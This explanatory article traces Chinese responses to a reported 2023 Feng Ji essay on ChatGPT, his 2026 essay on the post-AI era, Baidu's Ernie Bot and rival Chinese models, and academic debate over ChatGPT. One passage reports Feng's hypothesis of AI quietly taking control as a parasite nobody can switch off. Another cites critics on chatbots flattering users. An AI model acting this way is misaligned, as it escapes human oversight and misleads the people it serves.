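# How China's Public and Tech Industry Reacted to Feng Ji's 2023 Essay on ChatGPT

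## Feng Ji, ChatGPT's arrival in China and what the essay said

Feng Ji (冯骥) is the co-founder and chief executive of the Chinese studio Game Science and the producer of its game *Black Myth: Wukong*. In 2023 he reportedly published an essay that called ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, the most important event of the era and went viral in China. No copy of the essay has surfaced, nor has any second-hand account that quotes or dates it. Its title, platform, length and reasoning are therefore unknown, and it is not certain that Feng wrote it.

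In early 2023 Feng was known mainly for an unreleased game. He had worked at the Chinese technology company Tencent on the online role-playing game *Asura*, and in June 2014 he founded Game Science with Yang Qi. All seven founding members had worked on *Asura*. They started with mobile games because that market was growing quickly and the studio needed income to survive. *100 Heroes* (2015) attracted 500,000 players in its first month and nearly 800,000 in its first year, and *Art of War: Red Tides* followed in 2016. Yang had wanted to make a single-player game after *100 Heroes*, but the studio shelved the idea as too expensive and too risky.

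Game Science began work on *Black Myth: Wukong* in 2018, after noticing that Steam, the online store for PC games, had more users from China than from the United States. The studio released the first trailer in August 2020 to recruit staff. The trailer went viral, and the team of about 30 received more than 10,000 résumés. The game came out in August 2024 and sold 20 million copies in its first month. Feng's 2023 essay therefore appeared after the trailer had made him well known but before the game's sales made him far more famous.

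Feng had already written a well-known essay in 2007, *Who Murdered Our Games?* (谁谋杀了我们的游戏). It criticized the Chinese games industry from the perspective of a game planner, who designs a game's rules and content. He argued that many games fail before they leave development because their makers are not excited about them. He also accused the industry of treating players like livestock in its pursuit of engagement and profit.

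OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It answered users' typed questions and instructions in fluent text and could continue the conversation. It ran on a large language model from the GPT-3.5 series, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous amount of writing, then adjusted using people's judgments of which answers were better. The usual Chinese term for such systems is 大模型, "large model", which also covers networks trained on images and other data. In *Surprising Advances in Generative Artificial Intelligence Prompt Amazement—and Worries*, Mackenzie (2023) wrote that ChatGPT had reached the milestone set by the computing pioneer Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine must chat with a person and convince them that it is human. Mackenzie added that the test is no longer an adequate definition of AI.

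OpenAI refused ChatGPT registrations from mainland China and Hong Kong, and a new account needed a phone number from an approved country. Some people got around this with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, and a foreign number rented online. Others bought accounts from resellers, or used small Chinese apps and websites that passed their questions on to OpenAI's models. Many more people knew ChatGPT only from screenshots and articles, so many readers of a Chinese essay about it in early 2023 would never have tried it.

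The missing date matters because AI chatbots changed quickly that spring. OpenAI released GPT-4, a considerably stronger model, on 14 March 2023, and the search company Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot, its answer to ChatGPT, two days later. If Feng wrote in February, he was judging the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, and Baidu had announced its rival but not yet shown it. If he wrote in April, he could have been responding to either launch. The phrase "most important event of the era" would be a bolder judgment in February than in April.

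The 2023 essay is easy to confuse with a much later one by Feng. On 27 November 2026 he published *后AI时代最重要的问题*, "The Most Important Question of the Post-AI Era", which asks how society should value people once AI has replaced most human labor. According to Jiexin (介心, 2026), in the commentary *冯骥的8000字长文*, it was the first post on a WeChat public account (a channel for articles inside the app) that Feng had opened that day, so an essay from 2023 must have appeared somewhere else. Like the reported 2023 essay, the 2026 one spread fast and has "most important" in its title. Someone could have misremembered it as an essay from 2023, though nothing found so far settles this.

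In *后AI时代最重要的问题* (冯, 2026), Feng recalls that the question of what people would do if no job required them had troubled him for several years, and that he had jotted down scattered thoughts about it. Those could include a public essay about ChatGPT, but they could just as well be private notes.

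## How the essay spread and who answered it

There is no record of how the 2023 essay spread. A long post by a Chinese games executive would usually appear first on Weibo, a microblogging platform where posts spread through reposts and trending lists, or on a WeChat public account. Games and technology outlets would then republish it, and users of the question-and-answer site Zhihu would argue about it. No repost, republished copy or Zhihu thread has been found, so there are no figures for views, reposts or comments.

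There are also no known direct replies from named people, whether agreeing with the essay, asking how a studio could use ChatGPT in practice, or doubting that a game producer could judge AI. There is no sign that Feng answered a critic either.

Other Chinese games executives were also discussing the technology. *Using ChatGPT Will Separate Winners From Losers, Chinese Game Firms Say* (Lv and Liu, 2023) reported on 15 February 2023 that Guo Weiwei, chief executive of Kingsoft's games company Xishanju, expected AI-generated content to change many parts of the industry within five years. Guo thought animation artists would become model trainers. He was speaking about generated content in general at an industry conference, not responding to Feng.

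Public interest in ChatGPT came in two waves, according to a chronology on the overseas Chinese site Wenxuecity (2023). In early December 2022, Chinese bloggers began to discuss the chatbot, mostly by translating tweets, and some scholars wrote about it on Zhihu. Interest fell after about a week, and for two months only bloggers who specialized in AI still wrote mainly about ChatGPT. Interest soared in February 2023, after the Spring Festival holiday, when Microsoft and Google made competing announcements. An essay published in January would have found few readers, while one published in February or March would have had a huge potential audience but also many competitors, making it easier for later writers to forget.

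### Whether the 2023 essay went viral

Feng's more provocative writing has tended to draw a visible public response. People still cite his 2007 essay on the games industry, and a Weibo post he wrote soon after the August 2020 trailer drew a strong backlash. If his ChatGPT essay reached a comparable audience, there should be evidence of a similar response.

A February 2026 article on the Chinese technology site 36Kr gives further reason for doubt, because it lists two viral posts by Feng about AI but does not mention a 2023 essay. In the first post, on 26 January 2025, Feng praised DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Hangzhou company DeepSeek, as an achievement that might affect the nation's fortunes. The second, on 9 February 2026, was about Seedance 2.0, a video generator from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

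That omission is evidence that the essay did not go viral, because a writer listing Feng's viral AI posts would probably have included an earlier one, especially one that had called ChatGPT so important so soon. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the writer was to remember the essay. Suppose, for illustration, that the writer had a 70% chance of remembering it if it had gone viral, and that the chance it went viral was 50% before considering the article. The omission would then lower that 50% to about 23%.

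An article's failure to mention a post does not prove that the post never existed, because writers can leave out real posts for ordinary reasons. Feng became far more newsworthy after his game came out in 2024, and a journalist might not have looked at anything earlier. Weibo users can also hide posts older than six months, and outside search engines cover WeChat articles poorly. Even widely read posts get left out. When Beijing News covered Feng's new essay on 27 November 2026, it mentioned his Seedance post but not his DeepSeek post, because the reporter was describing his views on AI and creative work and a post about a reasoning model did not fit.

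The claim that the 2023 essay went viral is therefore unsupported, and the essay probably did not spread as widely as Feng's later posts. It may have circulated on a smaller scale, for example among games developers in WeChat groups, which would have left fewer traces.

### The essay of November 2026

Jiexin wrote that a number of senior people in the games industry were sharing "The Most Important Question of the Post-AI Era" within two hours of Feng posting it. The essay is about 8,000 characters long. Beijing News published a summary at 21:33 the same evening. The next day, the business and technology site Huxiu carried Jiexin's commentary at 12:24 and the essay itself at 13:30.

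More coverage followed that afternoon. Eastmoney carried a report by the financial news outlet Yicai that the essay had flooded social media (*《黑神话：悟空》制作人长文刷屏*, 东方财富网, 2026). National Business Daily ran a short summary at 18:00, and the technology site IT Home reported heated discussion online. On 29 November the writer Tumotuo opened a response by remarking that the essay had flooded his own circle.

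Beijing News gave no readership figures, and Jiexin did not name the executives who shared the essay. The evidence that it went viral is the speed and number of the articles, and several outlets' use of the Chinese expression 刷屏, "flooding the screen". Ifeng (凤凰网, 2026), in *冯骥发8000字长文谈AI*, misdated the essay, reporting on 29 November that Feng had published it the day before, although Beijing News had already covered it on the 27th.

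Three events prompted Feng to write: the record-breaking launch of *Grand Theft Auto VI*, news that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and surprisingly polished browser games that people had made with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. He defines the post-AI era as the period when AI exceeds most human intelligence in most fields. Earlier machines replaced muscle, he argues, so workers could move into jobs that needed more thought. AI replaces the thinking, which leaves hundreds of millions of people with no higher kind of work to move to, and models learn new skills faster than people can. Intelligence once existed only in people, so employers had to pay for their time. Now that it runs in data centers, anyone with enough capital can buy it for the price of electricity. In entertainment, Feng expects the most famous franchises, along with works that AI makes for individual users, to squeeze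 out ordinary creators. AI has given everyone the tools to create, but not an audience, computing power or income. As Ifeng summarized his remedy, society should keep pay for work as its main principle but take a public dividend from the extra wealth that AI creates by replacing workers, and divide it equally per head. Feng considers this a right, not charity, because models learned from thousands of years of human culture. In his view, everyone therefore already holds founding shares in them, and nobody should have to prove that they are useful.

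### Replies to the 2026 essay

Jiexin agreed with the central claim and restated it in economic terms, arguing that businesses can now substitute machines for human thinking much more easily and no longer need people to obtain intelligence. Jiexin also asked who would receive the other nine parts if AI made production ten times as large.

The first of Jiexin's two main criticisms concerned the claim that taste and judgment are now scarcer than output, which the commentary attributes to Feng and calls the most widely shared line in the essay. Jiexin answered that the ability to bear the consequences of a decision is scarce, while taste and judgment never were. Feng could lose money and years of work if *Black Myth: Wukong* failed, whereas an AI model loses nothing when its advice is bad. The line is hard to trace to the essay, since the detailed summaries by Ifeng and TechWeb (2026), in *“去死吧，赛博朋克”*,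 do not include it.

The second criticism was that Feng names the problem of distribution without solving it, because freeing people from having to prove their usefulness costs money and only public institutions can guarantee that freedom. Jiexin compared a wealthy employer who offers this comfort to a landlord telling a tenant that money doesn't matter. The objection is fair about the practical details, but Jiexin passed over Feng's proposal for an equal dividend. Feng says who should receive the money and why, though he is much less clear about how a government would collect it.

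In *谁拥有财富？*, the news and commentary site Guancha (观察者网, 2026) praised Feng for asking who will own the wealth while the technology industry talks mainly about how much there will be. It then asked where the money for the proposed dividend would come from. A government could tax AI companies' profits or the gains from automation, or it could own shares in the companies or some of the computing infrastructure. Each option has difficulties, and companies might move their profits abroad.

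Guancha preferred broad public shareholding, through pension funds and public investment funds, to a dividend alone. It argued that if a few companies own the models, chips and power supply, a monthly payment would still leave most people dependent on them. The two positions are closer than Guancha suggests, because Feng already describes people as shareholders. According to the summaries, his shares entitle people to income, while Guancha's would also give the public a stake in the companies and infrastructure, and potentially some influence over them.

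Guancha was more skeptical of Feng's forecast that human labor would lose its value. It argued that completing a task is different from taking responsibility for a job, and that a hospital cannot hand all responsibility for treatment to a model. It also argued that cheaper intelligence could create demand, for example by letting small firms afford legal advice or data analysis. But it conceded that AI might meet much of the new demand itself, as Feng fears. It also thought lower development costs could support many small games for particular audiences, a middle ground between the giant franchises and the personalized works that Feng expects to survive.

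Guancha also objected to Feng's account of AI as a public good. It argued that the knowledge came from human culture, but companies paid for the research, chips and data centers and took the financial risk. Feng partly allows for this. Ifeng reported that he thinks scientists and entrepreneurs who take large risks deserve generous returns, but not permanent ownership of what humanity built together.

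Neither reply dismissed Feng for making games. Jiexin thought his position made him more credible, since people inside the AI industry usually have a model or computing power to sell, or investors to attract. Feng uses AI in his work but doesn't depend on selling it. He still has an interest of his own, because he heads a company that owns a famous franchise and may profit from the winner-take-all market he describes. No answer from Feng to Jiexin or Guancha has surfaced.

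### What changed after 2023

Feng's standing helps explain why the 2026 essay spread so fast. In 2023, *Black Myth: Wukong* was unfinished. When it came out, Fortune (2024) reported that players and critics saw it as China's most serious attempt at a blockbuster for PCs and consoles. In March 2026, it became the first big-budget Chinese game to win a national government publishing award, according to the technology site DoNews. By that June, it had sold more than 30 million copies, according to a National Business Daily headline.

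By October 2026, even a few sentences from Feng could make news. When he recommended *Phantom Blade Zero*, a game from another Chinese studio, that month, his support became a news hashtag, as China Blue News (中国蓝新闻, 2026) showed in *冯骥发文支持影之刃零*. An essay by him in 2023 would not have started with that much attention, so the 2026 reaction is a poor guide to how quickly it would have spread.

His subject also changed. In the 2023 essay he reportedly assessed the importance of a single product, and in his January 2025 post on DeepSeek he praised a single model. In February 2026 he turned to AI's effects on his own trade. After trying Seedance 2.0, he declared that the childhood of AI-generated content was over and predicted that anyone would soon be able to make realistic fake videos, putting unprecedented strain on copyright and content review. By November he was writing about jobs, income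 and human dignity across the whole economy.

One passage in the November essay comes close to the judgment that the 2023 essay supposedly made. Feng suggests, as a deliberately outrageous hypothesis, that AI may have begun to take control of the world four years earlier, which would be November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. He compares AI to a parasite that keeps its host alive and rewards the host for feeding it. In this scenario, people use AI because it saves them effort, competition forces their rivals to use it too, and eventually power grids and finance depend on it so heavily that nobody can switch it off. Feng developed the idea with a colleague over a meal and then with an AI model, which also condensed it for the essay.

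## Baidu's Ernie Bot and the race to build a Chinese ChatGPT

The race to build a Chinese ChatGPT is better understood as background to Feng's 2023 essay than as a result of it. Baidu began its push in late 2022, and no founder or investor is known to have cited the essay.

### Baidu's announcement and launch

Baidu had released its first Ernie language model in 2019, so it had more experience than most of its Chinese rivals. Robin Li, its co-founder and chief executive, tried ChatGPT soon after its release and thought it was a big advance in generating text. People kept asking him whether Baidu had anything similar. In *李彦宏复盘文心一言* (Founder Park, 2023), an interview with a publication for start-up founders, Li said that Baidu had made a direct equivalent partly because of public opinion. He added that he might have built something more original if people in China had had full access to ChatGPT.

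On 7 February 2023, Baidu said that it would finish internal testing of Ernie Bot in March. Its Hong Kong shares closed 15.6% higher that day at HK$162.90, their highest close in almost a year (Liu, 2023, *Baidu Nears 12-Month High After Revealing Plan to Launch ChatGPT-Like Bot*). On an earnings call later that month, Li said that Baidu would add the bot to its search engine first, and would also offer the model through its cloud business so that other companies could build products on it (transcript in Pekingnology, *Chinese views on ChatGPT and Baidu's upcoming alternative*).

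Li had promised a March launch without knowing whether the bot would be ready. He told Founder Park that he did this to make the team work faster. The team assumed he meant 31 March, but Li was due to speak at a business forum on 17 March, where everyone would ask about Ernie Bot. As the head of a listed company, he could not tell some investors things he had not told the rest. In late February he therefore chose 16 March, the day before the forum.

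Many people expected Ernie Bot's launch to go badly. In *Countdown to ERNIE*, Zhang (2023) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Baidu employees were uneasy about the rush and that some had sold their shares. Zhang also translated a popular technology blogger who predicted that Ernie would be "an idiot". The blogger pointed to Baidu's image generator, which had drawn an American flag behind a "patriotic cat". Baidu responded by blocking the word "patriotism", which hid the fault without correcting it. The blogger still saw a commercial case for launching early, since even a rushed product would put Baidu ahead of other Chinese companies.

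At the launch in Beijing, Li used slides and recordings rather than a live demonstration to show Ernie Bot naming a company, writing a business newsletter and composing a poem. He admitted that the product was not perfect and said he was launching it because the market demanded it. Baidu's shares fell by as much as 10% and closed 6.4% lower, erasing about $3 billion of its value, according to *Investors didn't think much of Baidu's ChatGPT-competitor debut* (Taylor, 2023). About 2 million people watched on WeChat, and many wrote "That's it?" at the end, according to Silicon UK's *Baidu Shares Rise On Positive Ernie AI Reviews*.

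The shares closed 13.8% higher the next day, at HK$142.40 (Liu, 2023, *Baidu Shares Recover As Users Line Up to Test ChatGPT-Like Ernie Bot*). That was about 6.5% above the price before the launch, though still 13% below the February peak. Investors had first judged the presentation, and a day later they had the first reports from users, including Bank of America's analysts, who were satisfied with the bot's advice, analysis and writing.

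### What the first users thought

Baidu limited access to Ernie Bot at first, giving codes to 650 business partners (Zhang, 2023, *Baidu's ERNIE*) and requiring ordinary users to have an invitation. One technology blogger with more than 2.4 million Weibo followers compared it with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology. The blogger said there was a definite gap, but not an "insanely big" one, and that Ernie did better on some questions (Baptista and Xue, 2023, *UPDATE 1-Baidu's Hong Kong shares rebound as users test ChatGPT-like Ernie bot*).

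The Chinese AI publication AI Era asked Ernie how many chickens and rabbits were in a cage with 10 heads and 18 legs. Ernie correctly replied that the numbers seemed wrong, since ten such animals would have at least 20 legs. Zhang noted that ChatGPT often insisted on answering impossible questions of this kind. A detailed review on Zhihu gave Ernie 65 points out of 100 and GPT-4 90. The reviewer found Ernie fast and good at mathematics but clumsy in its wording and weak at code, according to The China Project's *How good is Ernie, China's answer to ChatGPT?* (2023). In Reuters' own tests, reported in *China's Baidu reveals more capabilities of AI-powered chatbot Ernie* (2023), Ernie wrote Chinese well but made factual errors and avoided political questions. Together, these small, informal trials suggested that Ernie was usable but worse than the best American models.

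Li's assessment changed within days. At the launch he said that Ernie Bot was close to ChatGPT or even GPT-4. In the interview that Founder Park published on 24 March, he put it at roughly ChatGPT's level in January. He also said that Ernie had scored about 40 points below ChatGPT in an internal comparison, and that the team had thought it could fix the problems in a little over a month. The team fixed most of them, but ChatGPT had also improved, and a second comparison showed a gap of 70 points. Li's estimate that Baidu was only a month or two behind looks optimistic, because ChatGPT was improving faster than Ernie.

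Baidu later made stronger claims. In June, citing a test by a state newspaper, it said a new version of Ernie beat the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT in general ability and GPT-4 on several Chinese-language tasks. The public could not easily check this because Baidu did not open Ernie Bot to everyone until 30 August. By October, Li was saying Ernie was not inferior to GPT-4, as Fortune (2023) reported.

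### The rivals

Other large companies moved almost as quickly. Alibaba confirmed on 8 February that it was testing a similar chatbot, according to lecture slides by 胡 (2023). 钛媒体's *中国大模型简史03*, a 2026 history of the race, dates the main launches to a few days in April. The internet security company 360 opened its model to business testers on 9 April. SenseTime, best known for image recognition, presented its SenseNova models the next day. On 11 April Alibaba showed Tongyi Qianwen, which it planned to add first to its office app DingTalk and its smart speakers. It also invited companies to build custom versions with their own data. All three already had businesses that a model could improve, whereas the start-ups had to raise money to build one from nothing.

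The first well-known entrepreneur to try was Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the food-delivery company Meituan, who had retired in 2020. On the evening of 11 February he wrote on WeChat that he would put $50 million into an AI team and wanted neither a salary nor a title. Yang (2023) reports in *Meituan Co-Founder Rushes to ChatGPT Trend, Investing USD 50 Million to Start* that a day later he had decided to form a new team instead of joining an existing company, and that on 13 February he announced Light Years Beyond (光年之外), which he valued at $200 million. His money accounted for 25% of the shares, and he set aside the other 75% for researchers. Venture capital firms had already promised $230 million for the next round.

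Wang Huiwen gave little reason for all this. According to TMTPost's *Meituan's Co-founder Aims to Build OpenAI-style Company in China*, he said he was no expert in AI and that his only judgment so far was that he must take part. Wang Xing, Meituan's chief executive and his friend since university, then invested as well, saying large models made him excited and worried. Yu, in *Meituan CEO to invest in old friend's AI venture*, thought $50 million was far too little, but quoted training costs of $4.6 million for GPT-3 and up to $12 million for more sophisticated models. On those figures, the money would have covered several training runs, and salaries, chips and failed experiments would have strained the budget more.

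Light Years Beyond lasted less than five months as an independent company. Wang Huiwen stepped back because of ill health, and on 29 June Meituan agreed to buy the company. *China's Meituan Buys Co-Founder's AI Startup for USD285 Million* (Lu and Lv, 2023) reported that Meituan would pay $234 million in cash and take on $50.5 million of debts and other liabilities. The start-up held about $285 million in cash, or roughly $234 million after subtracting what it owed, so Meituan was paying almost nothing for its team of about 70 people or their research.

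Wang Xiaochuan, founder of the search engine Sogou, introduced his company Baichuan on 10 April. He spoke in a small meeting room in Beijing while workmen drilled on the floor above, preparing an office for Light Years Beyond. He and his friends had put in $50 million. His open letter noted that 131 days had passed since ChatGPT's release and argued that the chatbot had upset a division of labor dating from the Industrial Revolution. He also had a practical reason for starting Baichuan, since he considered search engines a business very close to large models. TMTPost's *Sogou Founder Wang Xiaochuan Aims to Create China's OpenAI* (2023) quoted his forecast that Baichuan could catch up with ChatGPT that year but would need two or three years to match GPT-4 and its successor. He was already training a model with 50 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. The first model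 Baichuan released, in June, had 7 billion.

Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures, called the moment a revolution that nobody should miss. On 19 March he announced a company, which became 01.AI, to build a platform and productivity software for a global market. He said that money and computing power were arriving.

DeepSeek, whose R1 model Feng would praise in 2025, came from High-Flyer, a fund that traded shares using mathematical models. High-Flyer announced its plans for the company on 11 April and named it in May. According to *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), its founder, Liang Wenfeng, wanted to reproduce ChatGPT and also to research artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. Liang avoided venture capital because those investors need an exit and would press for products too early. He could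 do without their money because High-Flyer had its own profits and had built up a stock of 10,000 AI chips.

By late May, a report presented at a Beijing technology forum had counted 79 Chinese models with at least a billion parameters, and people had begun to call the contest the "war of a hundred models" (百模大战). Some of those models predated ChatGPT, so not all 79 were responses to it. Hou Zhenyu, a Baidu vice president, doubted that every company needed its own model.

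### Where entrepreneurs saw an opening

Founder Park held several discussions about what opportunities remained for smaller companies, and reposted them in September 2026. In a round table first published on 14 March 2023, Zhou Ming, the founder of the language-technology company Langboat, argued that many business tasks did not need ChatGPT. For example, a model with a billion parameters might judge whether a customer review is positive about as well as one with 175 billion, at far lower cost. Huang Minlie, a Tsinghua University professor with his own start-up, told Founder Park that OpenAI's lead came largely from its customers, because their requests showed the company what people wanted and it used that data to improve each new version. On this view, Chinese companies needed users as much as better algorithms, which supports Li's decision to launch an imperfect product.

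Another conversation took place on 31 March, a week after OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT use outside services such as travel sites. Li Zhifei, the founder of the voice-technology company Mobvoi, told Founder Park that WeChat was the most suitable place for a Chinese personal assistant because it already held so much information about its users. He also thought many people would find such an assistant hard to accept for the same reason. Wang Junyu, the founder of the app store Wandoujia, agreed that WeChat could succeed but warned that if a new tool works 70% of the time, users must repeat the other 30% of tasks the old way, and some will give up.

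Robin Li was more encouraging and told founders not to worry about whether the market was big enough. But he had an interest in saying so, since Baidu hoped to sell those founders access to Ernie through its cloud.

### What stood in the way

In February 2023, Xiao Fang, a reporter at the business news outlet Jiemian, attracted wide attention with an article that blamed Chinese internet companies themselves. Zhang (2023) translated parts of it in *China's ChatGPT Fever*. Xiao first complained about training data. English accounted for 60.4% of the content on the world's top 10 million websites and Chinese for only 1.4%, although the two languages had similar numbers of users. Platforms had filled the Chinese internet with material meant to kill time, and each kept its content inside its own app, where other companies could not collect it. Xiao said Plato, an earlier Baidu chatbot, sounded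 like a low-class internet troll.

The figures support only part of this. They count websites, so they leave out the huge amount of Chinese text in apps such as WeChat. They are better evidence that Chinese text was hard to collect than that it was scarce. Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter that published the translation, pointed out in Zhang's later article that ChatGPT was very good at Chinese even though OpenAI had done little training on human feedback in Chinese. A model could evidently carry over much of what it had learned from English, so a company could work around the handicap of scarce Chinese data.

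Xiao's second complaint was that the big platforms spent their energy copying one another. Tencent was pushing into short video, Douyin into shopping and food delivery, and almost everyone into consumer loans. Graduates of the best universities worked on keeping people inside apps, and even companies that wanted to do research felt too insecure to commit to it. Later events partly support this complaint, since DeepSeek, which put research ahead of products, grew out of an investment fund that did not compete in these markets. Still, the rivalry did not stop Alibaba and Baidu from building competitive models.

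Other observers worried more about chips. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and many Chinese companies got around this by renting computing power abroad. The China Project reported that nobody knew how long Washington would allow this. Wu Hequan, a former vice president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a state newspaper that only a few Chinese companies had enough computing power for something like ChatGPT. He advised the others to apply AI in industry instead of building chatbots.

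The government wanted both Chinese models and control over them. On 13 February, Beijing's city government promised to support leading companies in building models comparable to ChatGPT. At a press conference on 24 February, a Reuters journalist asked the science ministry about the chatbot. Chen Jiachang, who headed the ministry's department for new technology, said that large language models already had some features of general AI and that ChatGPT had many possible uses. He promised more basic research, wider use of AI, and a system to keep it secure and controllable. The minister, Wang Zhigang, added that China had taken ethical measures for AI, as it had for any new technology. In Pekingnology's translation of their answers, both officials spoke warmly about the technology but named no new program for building a Chinese equivalent.

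Chatbots were hard to control because nobody can fully predict what they will write. According to The Decoder's *Between censorship and innovation*, an executive at one Chinese technology company told Nikkei Asia that it would not add ChatGPT to its platforms even without a ban, because the authorities would hold the platform responsible for ChatGPT's answers. Ernie Bot ended the conversation when a user raised a sensitive subject. Caution also slowed improvement, because a company that limits its testers collects less of the user data that Huang considered so valuable.

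On 11 April, the same day Alibaba presented its model, China's internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI. The draft made companies legally responsible for what their models produced, as if they had written it themselves. The output had to reflect "core socialist values" and be true and accurate, a standard that no language model of the time could meet. Companies would also have to pass a security assessment before offering a service to the public, and would have three months to retrain a model that had generated forbidden content. The final rules, which took effect on 15 August, were milder. Companies had to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and models not offered to the public in China were exempt. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone two weeks later, probably because regulators had approved it, according to ChinaTalk.

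### The Chinese model makers since then

Baidu did not keep its early lead. Fortune (2025) reported that by February 2025 Baidu faced strong competition and had decided to make Ernie Bot free, while Alibaba had confirmed that it was working with Apple on AI for iPhones in China. Baidu had also kept its main models closed. Two days before Ernie Bot's launch, the start-up Zhipu had published the weights of a small model, so anyone could download and run it. DeepSeek and Alibaba also published their models' weights, and Baidu followed with Ernie 4.5 in June 2025. In late 2026, the best models with published weights are Chinese, and they trail the strongest American systems by some months.

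## The dispute over how much ChatGPT mattered

Throughout 2023, Chinese academics argued over claims like the one Feng reportedly made, that ChatGPT was an event of the highest importance. There is no sign that any of them was responding to his essay. Many agreed on the facts but disagreed about what makes an event important. Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, was one of the harshest critics, yet he began his 2023 article *“常人”“自欺”与聊天软件* ("'The They', Self-Deception and Chat Software") by calling ChatGPT's arrival the biggest event in international AI of 2022 and 2023.

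### Old techniques, new results

Xu argued that ChatGPT contained no real scientific innovation, because chatbots dated from the 1960s and deep learning, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting the connections between its units, was well established. OpenAI had combined the two and succeeded through "brute investment" (野蛮投入) in vast amounts of human text. He compared the training to a foreigner who speaks no Chinese learning martial arts at the Shaolin Temple. The pupil copies a move, the master smiles or scolds, and the pupil guesses again. A computer can guess fast enough to make this work, but in Xu's view it never learns what the moves mean. He concluded that a method not based on any insight into the structure of human intelligence could not keep improving.

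Zhang Cheng told the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao (2023) that ChatGPT integrated and improved existing techniques, and that it was too early to say whether the result was revolutionary. Zhang saw the innovation in the product's design, which put fluent conversation ahead of accuracy, whereas search engines had done the reverse.

The premise was largely right, but the conclusion was wrong. Large models kept improving, and by November 2026 AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis and settled several old questions about the limits of computation, as the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch discussed on their blog, Computational Complexity. The progress came partly from new engineering methods, especially training that rewards correct reasoning, rather than from more text alone or from a philosophical theory of the mind.

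Xu also tested ChatGPT on 17 February 2023 by asking it to write the last exchange between Brutus and Julius Caesar in a Shakespearean style. Its Brutus blamed irresistible forces and wished Caesar's soul peace in heaven, which is out of place for a Roman who lived before Christianity. When Xu asked separately why the historical Brutus had killed Caesar, ChatGPT gave the textbook answer about Caesar's concentration of power, which it had left out of the dialogue. Xu told it to include the history, and the dialogue improved noticeably but was still full of clichés.

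Finally, Xu supplied a motive that was half politics and half jealousy over a woman both men loved. In ChatGPT's version, Caesar has to point out that the two motives conflict, and Brutus replies that his love has gone beyond politics. Xu then wrote the scene himself. His Brutus keeps changing the subject to Cleopatra and the Senate, and his anger reveals his motives.

Xu concluded that ChatGPT could not portray self-deception, and he proposed that task as a new Turing test for whether software has a human writer's intelligence. His evidence is thin because he used one scene, wrote the rival version himself and judged both. No one appears to have repeated the test, so it is unclear whether the models of 2026 would pass. That November, Fortnow remarked that AI might make a good mathematician but was not a great artist, though he was talking about the beauty of proofs.

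Xu's explanation for the failure led him to a clearer prediction. He thought deep learning systems could not follow the connections across a novel as long as *War and Peace*, or read a new novel and chart the relationships between its characters, because they trained on short passages. This prediction proved wrong within a year. In February 2024 Google introduced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, enough for all of *War and Peace*. People now routinely ask AI systems to chart the characters of an unfamiliar novel.

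Much of the article was about ChatGPT's effect on people's thinking rather than its capability. Xu argued that ChatGPT mechanically repeats the beliefs of what Martin Heidegger called *das Man*, or "the They", the anonymous crowd whose opinions people adopt without thinking. OpenAI's contractor paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to rate text, and hurried raters tend to prefer conventional answers. Xu wrote that if ChatGPT had existed in Ptolemy's time, it would have kept marking Copernicus wrong. He also argued that it flattered people by adapting to their habits. Heavy users, in his view, would stop questioning its answers and slide into what Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith, in which people hide from themselves that they are free to choose differently.

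Better models are not evidence against this, and they could make the problem worse because people would have better reasons to trust them. The worry about flattery has held up well. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it was too flattering.

After GPT-4 came out, Xu wrote another article that took a more favorable view of ChatGPT's usefulness. He said Chinese scientists were already using it in their research, and that reports of students cheating had misled the public into thinking it was useless for serious work.

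### Whether it could replace people

Yang Wei, who teaches management at the Shanghai business school CEIBS, thought people were overestimating ChatGPT's direct impact. In CEIBS's *ChatGPT爆火,它会改变人类吗?* (2023), Yang drew on Herbert Simon, a founder of both AI and modern management theory. Simon held that people innovate and make decisions by starting from a problem, then searching for information and combining it. Yang argued that ChatGPT could not find a problem for itself because it only responded to questions, and that it was a poor tool for finding information because it put fluency ahead of accuracy. Yang concluded that AI could replace human workers only once it could innovate and make decisions on its own.

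Yang expected ChatGPT to make knowledge workers more productive and free them for harder tasks, but doubted that training with ever more data and computing power was the future of AI. In Yang's own trials, ChatGPT failed to recognize a variant Chinese spelling of the economist Joseph Schumpeter's name, and its answer about Elon Musk's contributions to AI omitted his early investment in DeepMind.

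The proof of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026 is a good test of Yang's condition. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two formulas that combine products made by taking one entry from every row and column of a square table of numbers. The determinant subtracts half of these products, while the permanent adds them all. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly. Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist, had asked whether any comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications could produce the permanent.

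Anthropic's AI-written proof showed that none can. For a table with *n* rows, the number of operations must grow at least as fast as 2 raised to a constant multiple of (log *n*)^(4/3). A fixed power *n*^*k* equals 2 raised to *k* log *n*, so the required number eventually exceeds it. A well-known research program had approached the problem through algebraic geometry, but the proof uses almost none, as Fortnow explained in his post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The proof splits the problem into two cases and handles one with diagonalization, a technique Fortnow had surveyed in 2000. The proof checker Lean verified the result.

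That is innovation by any ordinary standard, so Yang was wrong to think that a system which answers questions cannot innovate. The proof also counts against Xu's claim that such systems can only repeat the majority view, because it departed from the approach specialists had spent years developing. But Valiant had chosen the problem, so the proof doesn't show that AI can find important problems for itself. Another result that month came closer to showing this. OpenAI proved that its recent method for multiplying matrices was essentially the best possible for algebraic circuits, and Gasarch admitted he had never considered that someone might prove such a limit. He did not say whether a person or a model had decided to try.

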